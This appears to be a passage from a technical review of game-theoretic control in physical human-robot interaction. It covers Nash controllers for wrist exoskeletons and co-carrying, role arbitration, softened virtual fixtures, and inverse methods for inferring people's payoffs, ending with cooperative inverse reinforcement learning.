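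*Competition increases the effort put into a physical interaction task* reports an experiment in which pairs of people tracked a target while they could feel each other's movements. The researchers told them to compete, to collaborate or to improve their own performance, and kept the mechanical connection and the feedback the same in all three conditions. Competition raised effort, which the researchers measured from muscle activity. The partners' goals therefore affected how hard they worked, even though the task required the same effort each time.

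### Learning how the person pushes

To use any of these costs in a game, a robot needs to know how the person will act. In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human-robot interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) introduced a controller that identifies the person's control law during the movement and plays the Nash equilibrium against it. It performed better than controllers that act independently of the person. The robot minimised only its own error and effort, and it planned over an infinite horizon.

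*A Framework for Human-Robot-Human Physical Interaction Based on N-Player Game Theory* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows how a robot that carries an object with two people can estimate how heavily each person weights error. If a person pushes in proportion to the object's position error and velocity, the robot can measure the force and the movement and fit the person's gains by least squares, giving recent data more weight. It then uses these gains in the Riccati equations to calculate the person's weighting of error.

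The robot uses the result to set its own weight on error. The three partners' weights must add up to a fixed total, so the robot raises its weight when the people lower theirs. This keeps the task moving, but it also rewards people for holding back. In the example of the table in the doorway, the person and the robot each minimise $x^2+u_i^2$ over time and push with a gain of 0.577. If their two weights must total 2 and the person starts pushing as though error mattered half as much, the robot raises its own weight from 1 to 1.5. The person's gain drops to 0.22 and the robot's rises to 1.02. The person's cost, measured with their real weights, falls from 0.577 to 0.421 times the squared initial error. This is convenient for someone moving furniture, but a patient could use it to avoid exercise.

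Zou and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, moving an object back and forth over 20 centimetres. A similar set of equations generated the two people's forces, so the test shows that the robot can identify partners who fit its model. Real people may not push in proportion to error.

### Planning over the same horizon as the person

Hafs and colleagues, in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, identify two problems with an infinite horizon. First, it requires a system whose properties do not change over time and that needs no effort once it has settled, but a wrist holding up a weight needs constant effort against gravity. Second, a controller that learns only from the person's reactions to errors learns nothing when there are no errors, so it cannot identify the cost function of someone who performs the task well.

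Their *model predictive game* controller therefore plans over a short horizon of 1.5 seconds. The person and the robot know the path they are supposed to follow during that time. In the model, each one's torque, or turning force, has two parts:

$$u_i = -R_i^{-1}B^\top(\alpha_i + P_i\,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is the deviation from the path in position and velocity, $R_i$ is the weight on effort, and $B$ describes how torque affects the movement. The $P_i$ term corrects deviations. The $\alpha_i$ term accounts in advance for effects such as gravity and the next bend in the path. This second term remains even when $\xi$ is zero and depends on the person's weights, so the robot can learn from a person who makes no errors.

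The robot repeats three steps a hundred times a second:

1. It measures the movement and calculates the person's torque from it.
2. It adjusts its estimate of the person's weights so that the game reproduces the torque of the past quarter of a second. It tries at most six sets of weights each time, so that it finishes within a hundredth of a second.
3. It solves the game for the next 1.5 seconds with the new weights and applies only the first torque.

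The person's cost contains a weight $\theta_1$ on position error, a weight $\theta_2$ on velocity error and a weight of 1 on effort. The robot's cost in the experiments was

$$J_r=\frac12\int_{\tau}^{\tau+1.5}\left[\xi^\top Q_r\,\xi+(1.5-\lambda)u_r^2+(0.5+\lambda)u_h^2\right]dt.$$

As the assistance parameter $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the robot puts more weight on the person's effort and less on its own. It weights the person's effort a third as much as its own even at $\lambda=0$, and three times as much at $\lambda=1$.

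The example of the table in the doorway shows how this changes the equilibrium. The person's cost remains $x^2+u_h^2$, the robot's cost is $x^2+(1.5-\lambda)u_r^2+(0.5+\lambda)u_h^2$, and the horizon is infinite to keep the solution simple.

| $\lambda$ | Person's gain | Robot's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.23 |

As $\lambda$ rises, the robot pushes harder because its own effort counts for less and because a smaller error also means less work for the person. This gives the person less reason to push, so they push less even though their own cost function never changes.

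### What happened at the wrist

Hafs and colleagues tested the controller with 30 healthy young adults, each wearing a robotic exoskeleton on the right wrist. The exoskeleton carried a one-kilogram load. Participants bent that wrist up and down to keep a disk on a moving path, and the screen showed the next 1.5 seconds of the path.

Ten people took part in the first experiment, with $\lambda$ at 0.5. They tracked the path actively for one minute and relaxed for another, in both orders. The estimate of $\theta_1$ rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and fell quickly when they relaxed. The estimates of $\theta_2$ were too small to distinguish the two conditions, so the rest of the analysis relies on $\theta_1$.

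The other 20 people first alternated between trials with and without the robot's help. The robot again used $\lambda=0.5$. With its help, people exerted less torque, showed less muscle activity and followed the path more accurately. This shows that the assistance works, but not that it needs game theory, because the experiment did not test a simpler form of assistance. Hafs and colleagues compared their finite horizon with an infinite one only in simulation.

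People also differed consistently from one another. Over five two-minute trials with the robot, 74 per cent of the variation in $\theta_1$ was between people and 26 per cent was within the same person. The calculation used only periods in which the estimate had settled for at least ten seconds, so it excludes times when a person's behaviour was still changing. Ten minutes of assisted movement per person is also too little to tell whether these differences would last from one therapy session to the next.

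Hafs and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ for the same 20 people, who each completed two trials at each of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, in random order. As in the table example, the person's torque fell and the robot's rose with every increase in $\lambda$. Wrist extensor activity also fell. Participants did not stiffen the wrist by tensing opposing muscles, an effort the torque measurement would have missed. Position error did not differ significantly between any two values of $\lambda$, so the robot took over work without a clear change in accuracy.

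Coordination, measured as the correlation between the person's torque and the robot's over ten-second windows, was higher at $\lambda=0.5$ and $0.7$ than at 0 or 1. At $\lambda=0.5$, the person and the robot each carried about half the load. People who had a high $\theta_1$ at one value of $\lambda$ tended to have a high one at the others, except at $\lambda=1$, where the robot did so much that people's behaviour became more alike. A therapist who wants to learn about a patient from the estimate of $\theta_1$ should therefore keep $\lambda$ below 1.

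The estimate of $\theta_1$ fell as $\lambda$ rose, which the simplest version of the model does not predict, because $\theta_1$ is supposed to describe the person's cost and $\lambda$ changes only the robot's. In the table example, the person pushes less even though their weight stays at 1. The participants may have cared less about error when the robot did more, or the estimate may have absorbed something that the model leaves out. Either way, the estimated $\theta_1$ describes how a person behaves with a particular robot setting, so a designer cannot use it unchanged for another.

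The model's predictions of the person's torque were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly because they were too low, compared with a cap of 2 newton metres on the robot's own torque. Hafs and colleagues suggest that noise in people's senses and muscles causes extra errors, which people use extra torque to correct. They still call their results "compelling evidence" that people control such interactions in a manner like game theory. The evidence is weaker than that, because a person who merely corrects whatever error remains would also push less when the robot pushes more, without forming any idea of the robot's strategy.

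The authors state several other limits. None of the participants had a movement disorder, and a stroke patient with involuntary muscle contractions might interact with the robot in more complex ways. The method assumes that the robot knows the intended path and that nothing limits the person's or the robot's torque. It has worked for several joints at once only in simulation.

### Deciding who leads

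In the wrist experiments, both sides followed the same line on a screen. When a person and a robot carry a large panel together, they may plan different paths because the person can see an obstacle that the robot cannot detect, or because the panel blocks the person's view. The controller then needs *role arbitration*, a rule for how much each side leads at each moment.

Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, built such a rule by switching between two games. Their robot arm behaves like a virtual mass with damping, which moves in response to the person's measured force and a force that the controller calculates. The controller estimates where the person wants to go by shifting a target in the direction of the person's push. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 then decides who leads:

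- Above 0.5, the controller treats the game as cooperative. It minimises $\alpha J_h+(1-\alpha)J_r$ and follows a blend of the two paths, so that the robot helps the person go where the person is heading.
- Below 0.5, it plays the Nash equilibrium, with the weights shifted towards the robot's planned path. The robot then pulls the arm back to that path.

Franceschi and colleagues vary $\alpha$ from moment to moment with the danger, whereas a bargaining rule would choose it by dividing the gains from an agreement. They lower $\alpha$ when the arm nears an obstacle, the edge of its workspace or a posture in which it can hardly move in some directions. They also lower it near the final target, where the robot can place the object more precisely than the person. The controller combines these conditions using *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement such as "the obstacle is close" can be partly true,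 so $\alpha$ changes gradually.

Five people, one of whom had never used a robot, moved the arm by a handle in three tasks. Franceschi and colleagues compared their controller with *impedance control*, which pulls the arm towards the planned path like a spring, and *manual guidance*, in which the arm follows any push.

| Task | Game controller | Impedance control | Manual guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
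| Avoid an obstacle known only to the robot | Almost always succeeded | Almost always succeeded | Collided |
| Avoid an obstacle known only to the person | No collisions, best at staying in the workspace | No collisions | No collisions, but two people overextended the arm and triggered emergency stops |
| Reach an extra point known only to the person | Precise | Could not reach it | Precise |

Each standard controller failed at one task, and the game controller succeeded at all three. The game controller also reached the final position about as precisely as impedance control and more precisely than manual guidance. Impedance control generally required the most force from people. Manual guidance required less force than the game controller in the first task, because under manual guidance the robot never pulled people away from the obstacle. It required similar force in the second task and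 more in the third. Of the six statistical comparisons of force, five gave $p$ values between 0.0003 and 0.013, and the sixth gave 0.956.

The results are promising for a controller for carrying objects with people, but they do not show that switching between two games caused the success. The weight $\alpha$ also changed the costs in both games, and the experiment did not test a controller that changed $\alpha$ while staying in one game, or a spring that stiffens near danger. Franceschi and colleagues describe their controller as behaving like assisted manual guidance when there is no danger and more like impedance control when there is, which a variable spring could also do. They avoided variable springs because changing the stiffness during a movement can be complex and risky.

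The instructions also removed most of the conflict. Participants knew the robot might take control, and the researchers had asked them to let it lead when they felt this happen. Someone who was sure the robot was wrong might have pulled harder, and the controller would then have shifted its estimate of the person's target further away while still pulling towards its own path.

### When Nash control pushes back too hard

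The simulated driver and steering system worked against each other at their Nash equilibrium, and a robot that guides a person's hand can cause the same problem. *Virtual fixtures* are computed forces that keep an operator's tool on a path or out of a forbidden area. A strong fixture pushes back even when the operator leaves the path on purpose.

Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, weakened the fixture by adding a penalty for departing from the person's own command. In a version with one number for each quantity, the robot's cost gains the term

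$$\tau(u_r-\alpha u_h)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the softness and $\alpha$ scales the person's command. With every other constant set to 1, the robot's best force is

$$u_r=\frac{-x+\tau u_h}{2+\tau}.$$

At $\tau=0$ the robot corrects half of the error $x$ and ignores the person's command. At $\tau=2$ it corrects a quarter of the error and adds half of the command. As $\tau$ grows further, the robot follows only the person's command.

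Twelve people used a handheld device to track a moving point in three dimensions. They did this with a conventional fixture, with no help, and with six levels of softness ($\tau$) from 0 to 8. Around $\tau=2$, they tracked about as accurately as with the conventional fixture, and the device resisted their movements much less. They also reported less workload and a stronger feeling of control. When $\tau$ was 5 or higher, their accuracy moved closer to what it was without help.

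Inui and Ryu counted any force against the person's movement as conflict, including useful corrections such as a force that stops a hand from moving away from the target. Weaker guidance therefore has an advantage on this measure. The reports of workload and control are better evidence that people preferred the softer robot. The study provides less evidence about Nash equilibria, because the controller takes the person's command as given and calculates only the robot's best response.

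### Who keeps the table level with the doorway

Two carriers must also respect limits that neither can satisfy alone. The distance between them has to match the length of the table, and no part of the table may hit the door frame. Each carrier's allowed moves therefore depend on what the other does. Game theorists call a solution of such a game a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, and a single game often has many.

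Suppose the person and the robot must together move the table at least one unit away from the frame, so that $u_h+u_r\ge 1$, and each minimises the square of its own contribution. If each contributes 0.5, neither can do less without the table hitting the frame. The same is true if the person contributes 0.05 and the robot 0.95. Every such split is an equilibrium, and the players' objectives do not determine which one they reach.

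The usual method gives both players the same penalty for breaking the shared limit, which here produces an equal split. *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) lets the penalties differ. If the person has a share $s$ of the responsibility and the robot has $1-s$, the person contributes exactly $s$ in this example.

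Pustilnik and Borrelli simulated a person and a robot carrying a three-metre load. With $s=0.05$, which gave the robot most of the responsibility, the person walked straight to the goal and the robot took a longer route. With equal responsibility and an obstacle, the equilibrium gave the person a complicated path that a real person would struggle to follow reliably. The unequal split suits the carriers' abilities better, since the robot could move twice as fast as the person and accelerate five times as hard.

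No people took part, and both carriers followed the equilibrium in the scenario with $s=0.05$ and no obstacle. A real person does not know $s$. If the robot takes most of the responsibility and the person also steps aside, they may both move too far. If the robot leaves half of the responsibility to a person who assumes the robot will handle all of it, the table may hit the frame. An equal split of responsibility is therefore a poor default for carrying objects with people, but an unequal split works only if the person's expectations roughly match it.

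### Taking turns instead of pushing together

In some conflicts it may be better for only one side to act, as in Banik and Hovakimyan's theoretical model of takeovers. In the one-step steering conflict, for example, the driver and the machine have targets of 1 and −1, and each has a cost of 2 at the Nash equilibrium.

A driver with sole control steers 0.5, and the car ends up at 0.5. The driver's cost is then 0.5 and the machine's is 2.25. If the machine has sole control, the costs are reversed. Giving each side control half the time therefore results in an average cost of 1.375 each, compared with 2 each when they steer against each other. The car also moves to one side instead of going straight ahead, which matters if a pedestrian is standing in the middle.

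The gain disappears if the person and the robot both try to take control at once, or if a person who has been relaxing cannot respond quickly when the robot hands control back. Franceschi and colleagues reduced the first problem by telling people to yield. A robot working with untrained people would need to make the handover clear through its movements or forces, and to estimate from the person's response whether they had accepted it.

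## Inferring a person's payoffs from behaviour

A designer can choose the robot's payoffs but has to estimate the person's, and one way is to infer them from the person's behaviour. Someone who regularly takes a longer route to keep away from a robot presumably values the distance more than the time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a computational method for making such inferences. It takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward, another word for a payoff, that would explain it. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

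### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose a delivery robot is parked in a corridor. A person can squeeze past it in 4 seconds or walk around it in 6. The engineer first lists *features*, which are measurable things the person might care about. Here they are the time taken and whether the person passes close to the robot (1) or not (0). The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$R = -\theta_t \times \text{seconds} - \theta_c \times \text{close pass}.$$

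The engineer then needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual rule makes better options more likely without making them certain. Each option's probability is proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, where the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of walking around is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\theta_c - 2\theta_t)\right)}.$$

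The fitted weights are the ones that maximize the *likelihood*, which is the product of the probabilities of all the observed choices. If the person walks around in 73 of 100 trips, the likelihood peaks where $P = 0.73$, so $\theta_c - 2\theta_t$ is about 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, so the engineer needs data from a second situation. If the person chooses the way around in only 27 of 100 trips when it takes 8 seconds, then $\theta_c - 4\theta_t$ is about −1, and the two equations give $\theta_t = 1$ and $\theta_c = 3$. For this person, one close pass is as bad as losing three seconds.

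The same method works for long movements such as a lane change, with whole trajectories replacing the two routes. The likelihood is then highest when the model's trajectories have the same average features as the observed ones.

### When the robot is not scenery

A parked robot can be modelled as part of the environment, but a robot at a doorway also makes choices. In the doorway game, the person receives 5 for going first, 2 for going second, 1 if both wait and 0 if both go. Suppose the robot always goes and the person always waits. An engineer who models this robot as part of the environment would fit one reward for going and another for waiting, and would find that waiting has the higher reward. The person would seem to prefer waiting, even though going first has the highest payoff. The fit would keep improving as the gap between the two rewards grows, because the person never goes.

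If the person's waiting is a best response to the robot going, it shows only that they prefer waiting (a payoff of 2) to both going (a payoff of 0). It doesn't show what they would do if the robot waited, because the robot never has. The engineer's fitted reward predicts that they would still wait, but under the true payoffs they would go. A robot that relies on the fitted reward will continue to go first, so it will never collect evidence that the reward is wrong.

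The robot could find out by waiting now and then, although each time it would lose 2 points if the person goes and 3 if they both wait. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) studies this trade-off for a leader that does not know its follower's costs. The leader chooses actions partly to learn from the follower's response, and balances that information against its own costs.

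Including the robot's action among the features solves the doorway problem, but it isn't enough when the person anticipates how the robot will react. In the cursor game of Chasnov and colleagues, the person's cost included the term $\tfrac{2}{15}h$, which favours moving left. People who played against a machine that copied them immediately settled near $h = 0.2$, so $m$ was 0.2 as well. Suppose an engineer knows everything about the person's cost except the coefficient $b$ of this term, and takes the machine's action as fixed. Setting the slope of the cost to zero gives

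$$0.2 - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) + b = 0, \qquad b = -\tfrac{2}{15}.$$

The person moved right because the machine followed them, which lowered their cost. The coefficient has the right size but the wrong sign, so they seem to prefer moving right.

### Inverse games and how to solve them

An *inverse game* is the problem of finding payoffs that would make the players' behaviour an equilibrium, the reverse of the usual problem of finding an equilibrium from known payoffs. The engineer generally has to consider all the players together, because each one's behaviour is partly a response to the others.

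The most direct approach is *two-level optimisation*. An outer program selects payoffs, an inner program solves the game for them, and the outer program then adjusts the payoffs to bring the predicted behaviour closer to what people did. This works with any game solver, but requires solving a whole game for every set of payoffs tried. Some newer solvers also calculate how the equilibrium would shift if the payoffs changed slightly, which shows the direction in which to adjust them. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) uses this approach to train a neural network that represents the players' costs. On a social-navigation benchmark, the resulting policy performed about as well as the true policy and better than one that ignored interaction.

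A second approach avoids solving the game repeatedly by using the conditions that every equilibrium must meet. In the one-step steering conflict, give the driver a weight $\theta$ on path error, so that the driver's cost is $\theta(y-1)^2 + u_1^2$. At a Nash equilibrium, no small change in the driver's steering can lower this cost, so

$$\theta(y-1) + u_1 = 0.$$

If the driver steers 1 and the car ends up at $y = 0$, then $\theta = 1$. Real measurements contain errors, so there may be no weights that satisfy the conditions exactly. The engineer can then choose the weights that minimise the *residual*, the amount by which the conditions fail. Alternatively, the engineer can use the conditions as constraints and estimate the true movement together with the weights.

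Both approaches usually return a single best estimate, which *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) describes as a fundamental limit of maximum-likelihood methods. A *Bayesian* method instead assigns a probability to each possible set of payoffs and updates the probabilities after each action. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that the person values going first at 5 and one half that the value is 8. If the person waits while the robot goes, the probabilities stay at one half, because a person of either type would wait about 88 per cent of the time. If the person goes while the robot waits, the probabilities hardly change, because the two types would do so 98 and 99.9 per cent of the time. A single best estimate would not show that both values remain about equally likely.

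*Maximum-entropy* methods use the same noisy-choice rule as the corridor example. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) extends them from one decision-maker to several. It gives separate methods for Pareto-efficient behaviour, open-loop Nash equilibria and feedback Nash equilibria, so the engineer has to decide in advance how the players interact.

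### Recovering costs from noisy observations

A robot rarely sees everything that the equilibrium conditions require. It may measure where a car is but not its speed, and it cannot see how hard the driver is pressing the pedal. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, dealt with this by estimating the costs and the missing information at the same time. Their method solves

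$$\max_{\theta,\,x,\,u,\,\lambda}\; p(y \mid x, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x, u, \lambda; \theta) = 0.$$

Here $y$ stands for the noisy measurements, $x$ for the true movement, $u$ for the players' inputs and $\theta$ for their cost weights. The variables $\lambda$ measure how much a small change in the state at each moment would change each player's remaining cost. The constraint $G = 0$ combines the equations of motion with the condition that no player can lower their cost by slightly changing their own inputs. The method therefore looks for the movement that best fits the measurements among those that would be an open-loop Nash equilibrium for some weights.

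If every weight were zero, every movement would be an equilibrium, so the method must keep the weights away from zero. The problem is *nonconvex* because the unknown weights multiply the unknown movement, so the search can stop at a solution that is only the best nearby. Peters and colleagues start the search from the movement that best fits the measurements and obeys the equations of motion, and only then add the equilibrium conditions.

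They compared their method with an existing one that minimises the residual. That method first estimates the movement without using the game, then keeps the estimate fixed while fitting the weights. In effect, it treats each player as a separate decision-maker.

In the main simulation, two vehicles drove to fixed goals while avoiding each other. Each driver's cost had five weighted features: distance from the goal near the end of the encounter, closeness to the other vehicle, speed, turning and acceleration. Peters and colleagues generated 40 sets of measurements at each of 22 noise levels. Each estimate used one 25-second encounter. The measurements either included the vehicles' speeds or left them out.

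Without noise, both methods recovered the weights. As the noise grew, the existing method became inaccurate much faster than the other. It also sometimes produced weights for which the researchers could not solve the game, so those weights were useless for prediction.

| Measurements | Unusable estimates, existing method | Unusable estimates, Peters and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds included | 104 of 880 (12%) | 0 of 880 |
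| Speeds left out | 218 of 880 (25%) | 0 of 880 |

The researchers then gave both methods only the first 5 to 15 of an encounter's 25 time steps and had them predict the next ten. The new method predicted better from 5 steps than the existing one did from 15. In one example, a driver turned left early to avoid a vehicle that would come close only later. The new method modelled the rest of the encounter and attributed the turn to the driver's modest dislike of closeness. The existing method had to assume that the game ended with the last measurement, so it could explain the turn only if the driver had an extremely strong dislike of closeness. It then wrongly predicted that the vehicles would speed away from each other.

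The new method took longer to compute, but it also worked in a simulation of five cars on a highway, predicting the next 10 seconds of driving from the past 5. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) presented an earlier version that could estimate objectives only after an encounter had ended.

All of these drivers were simulated, and they played an open-loop Nash equilibrium with the kinds of cost that the method assumed. The experiments show that the method can recover payoffs when its model of the drivers is correct, but they do not test whether the model is correct for people.

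### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even perfect measurements leave some things about a person's payoffs undetermined, including their scale, because multiplying them all by ten changes none of the person's best responses. Peters and colleagues therefore ignored the overall size of each player's weights when they measured errors. In the corridor example, the choices show that a close pass is worth three seconds, but the weights are 1 and 3 only because the engineer set $\beta$ to 1. With $\beta$ at 2, the same choices would give weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Watching a person therefore can't supply the common scale that the utilitarian and egalitarian bargaining rules need.

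Many sets of payoffs can also explain the same equilibrium. At the mixed equilibrium of the doorway game, where both players choose at random, the robot goes two thirds of the time, which makes the person indifferent between going and waiting. An engineer who assumes this equilibrium can infer that the person gains twice as much by going when the robot waits as by waiting when the robot goes. The actual gains are 4 and 2, but 40 and 20 would fit equally well. This ratio also comes from the robot's behaviour rather than the person's. If a programmer had told the robot to go two thirds of the time, the engineer would mistake the programmer's choice for the person's preference.

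The estimate also depends on how the engineer assumes the players interact. Suppose a person and a robot carry the table through the doorway, each with the cost $qx^2 + u_i^2$ over time, and both push with a gain of 1. The engineer wants to estimate $q$, the weight on keeping the table centred.

| Assumption about the two carriers | Inferred weight $q$ |
|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 1 |
| They cooperate, with equal weights | 1 |
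| Open-loop Nash equilibrium | 2 |
| Feedback Nash equilibrium | 3 |

Depending on the assumption, the engineer could thus infer from the same movement that the carriers care up to three times as much about centring the table. Under a Nash assumption, each carrier leaves some of the work to the other, so the engineer needs a higher weight to explain how hard they push. Even if the engineer assumes Nash equilibrium, there may be several equilibria. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* points out that when the person's and the robot's rewards differ, a robot that could calculate every equilibrium would still not know which one the person was using.

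Finally, the person may not have been at an equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) allows for this by measuring how far an outcome is from equilibrium, adding up what each player could have gained by changing only their own action. If both players go at the doorway, each could have gained 2 by waiting, so the total is 4. If both wait, the person could have gained 4 and the robot 3, for a total of 7. The method looks for payoffs that minimise this total across all the observations, so an occasional collision adds to the total but doesn't rule out the payoffs. In a simulated market of competing firms, the method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an earlier approach based on equilibrium conditions gave degenerate estimates.

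*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) assumes only that the players have low regret over repeated play, not that their play is near an equilibrium. This assumption is more plausible for two colleagues who meet at a door every day than for strangers who meet once.

### How many encounters it takes

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) tests inverse methods on games much like the doorway, in which two players each choose to go or wait. One of its methods assumes a correlated equilibrium, as if each player followed a signal from a shared light. Another assumes that each player makes a noisy best response to the other's last action, and it estimates each player's rationality parameter along with the payoffs. The paper compares both with an older correlated-equilibrium method.

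In the first test, the payoffs depended on two weights per player, 0.3 and 0.7 for one and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. The researchers generated encounters from a correlated equilibrium and measured the average error in the estimated weights.

| Encounters | New correlated-equilibrium method | Noisy best response | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| 1,000 | 0.114 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
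| 2,000 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.126 |

Guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an average error of 0.15. After 500 encounters, the best methods were only slightly more accurate than this guess, and the noisy-response method was slightly less accurate. A robot that met the same person ten times a day would need more than six months to collect 2,000 encounters. The new correlated-equilibrium method also had an advantage because the data came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes.

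Features that vary between encounters can make payoffs easier to infer, as the second route did in the corridor. In a traffic simulator, the payoffs depended on the cars' speeds and distances, and the data again came from a correlated equilibrium. After 500 encounters, the average error was about 0.02 for the new method, 0.04 for the noisy-response method and 0.11 for the older method.

When simulated drivers crossed the intersection without coordination, the noisy-response method correctly predicted 72.6 per cent of their actions. Estimating the two rationality parameters instead of setting both to 1 did not improve this accuracy, but brought the predicted frequencies of the four outcomes closer to the data. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues did not report the accuracy of the correlated-equilibrium methods for this test, so the results don't show how much better the noisy-response method was.

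### Tests on human drivers

Studies with real drivers have mostly applied inverse reinforcement learning to one decision-maker at a time. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted rewards to recordings of ordinary driving, using 35 trajectories for learning and 15 for testing. During training, the drivers' actual trajectories became more likely under the model, and its features moved closer to theirs. Most drivers put a high weight on avoiding risk from the vehicles in front and behind, but their weights on speed, comfort and interaction with others varied, so a robot that modelled everyone as the same average driver would miss these differences.

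The same driver may also behave differently from one moment to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (Ozkan, Rocque and Ma, 2021) therefore learns a range of possible cost functions for each driver. In a driving simulator, this approach reproduced people's driving better than a model with one fixed cost function.

A model that fits past driving well may still fail to predict how someone will react to a robot. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) proposes a procedure for checking the driver models that automated vehicles use to plan around other people, and applies it to a model copied from one of the first such vehicle controllers. The model's weights are chosen to maximise the likelihood of a driver's own demonstrations, so matching those demonstrations is a weak test. The model's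 predictions also assume that the driver always maximises the reward. In the corridor example, a model with this assumption would predict that a person who walks around the robot 73 per cent of the time always does so.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* tests whether such a model is useful. The researchers first learned drivers' rewards with inverse reinforcement learning, then gave them to an automated car, which planned its actions by predicting people's best responses. In a driving simulator, the car earned a significantly higher reward from people's reactions than when it treated people as obstacles. This is evidence that predicting reactions helps, but not that the learned weights were accurate, because any model that predicted drivers would slow down for a merging car might have had a similar advantage.

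Na and Cole's steering studies and the wrist-exoskeleton study by Hafs and colleagues came closer to solving an inverse game with people because they fitted a person's costs within a Nash model. However, the fitted costs depended on the assumed model or the robot's settings.

### Estimating how far ahead a person reasons

A robot can also assume it knows the person's payoffs and try to learn how the person reasons. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* does this with *level-k* reasoning, in which each player best responds to a less sophisticated version of the other. The simplest simulated person ignores the robot. The first robot best responds to that person, the next person best responds to that robot, and so on, up to five levels for each.

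In the table example, with the original cost of $x^2+u_i^2$, a person who ignores the robot pushes with a gain of 1. The robot's best response is a gain of 0.41, and the person's best response to that gain is 0.67. The next best responses are 0.53 for the robot and 0.60 for the person, and the gains approach the feedback Nash value of 0.577.

While the person and the robot act together, the robot repeatedly predicts how the system would move if the person were at each of the five levels. For each level, it adds up the differences between the predicted and actual movement, and it gives higher probabilities to levels with smaller totals. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting all five levels by their probabilities.

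The 2026 paper tested this on a mathematical benchmark system and a simulated robot arm with two joints. Each simulated person switched among the five levels according to fixed probabilities, which the robot had to estimate. The paper measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On the benchmark, the divergence fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042 within 8 seconds. Estimation was harder on the arm. For a person who used the third level 83 per cent of the time, the robot's estimate was still only 36 per cent after a minute.

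On the benchmark, the robot's cost was 40 per cent lower than when it responded only to the most likely level, and 27.5 per cent lower than when it averaged its stored responses to all the levels. The robot's effort fell by more than three quarters, but the simulated person worked slightly harder than with either alternative, so a designer of an assistive robot might not consider this an improvement.

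Every simulated person also behaved according to one of the five levels at any moment, and the robot knew the task and the payoffs. With real people, the robot could mistake a difference in payoffs for a difference in reasoning, an ambiguity also present in Na and Cole's steering data. For example, if a person carrying the table pushes with a gain of 0.67 and the robot's gain is 0.41, the person may be anticipating the robot and putting a weight of 1 on centring the table, or ignoring the robot and putting a weight of 0.45 on centring.

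## Games in which one side does not know the payoffs

Methods for inferring payoffs usually assume that a person behaves the same whether or not a robot is learning from them. But someone who knows the robot is learning can change their behaviour to teach or mislead it. The person may also be trying to work out the robot's goals. Game theorists call such situations *games of incomplete information*, because at least one player does not know some of the payoffs.

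The economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard way to analyse these games in the 1960s. It gives each player a *type*, which is whatever that player knows privately, such as their own payoffs. The other players know only how likely each type is. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player chooses a strategy that maximises their expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and their own beliefs about the other players' types.

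Suppose that some delivery robots at the doorway are urgent, and delay lowers their payoff so much that they go whatever the person does. The rest are ordinary robots with the usual payoffs. The person cannot tell the two apart but knows that a share $r$ of robots are urgent. If the person expects ordinary robots to wait, they expect the robot they meet to go with probability $r$. The person does better to wait when $r$ is above 2/3, the same threshold as in the mixed equilibrium. They then wait for every robot, and an ordinary robot gets 4 instead of 2 because the person cannot rule out that it is urgent.

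### When only the person knows the shared payoff

Private information does less harm when both sides want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game in which the robot's payoff is the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers also call this an *assistance game*. It moves through a series of states. At each step, both players see the current state $s$, choose actions $a_H$ and $a_R$ at the same time, and receive the same reward:

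$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta).$$

The parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The person's action and the robot's action both influence the next state.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. The robot works to increase the person's reward instead of pursuing the same reward for itself, so a robot that sees someone making coffee learns to bring them coffee. The person also has a reason to teach, because what the robot learns will raise the reward they share.

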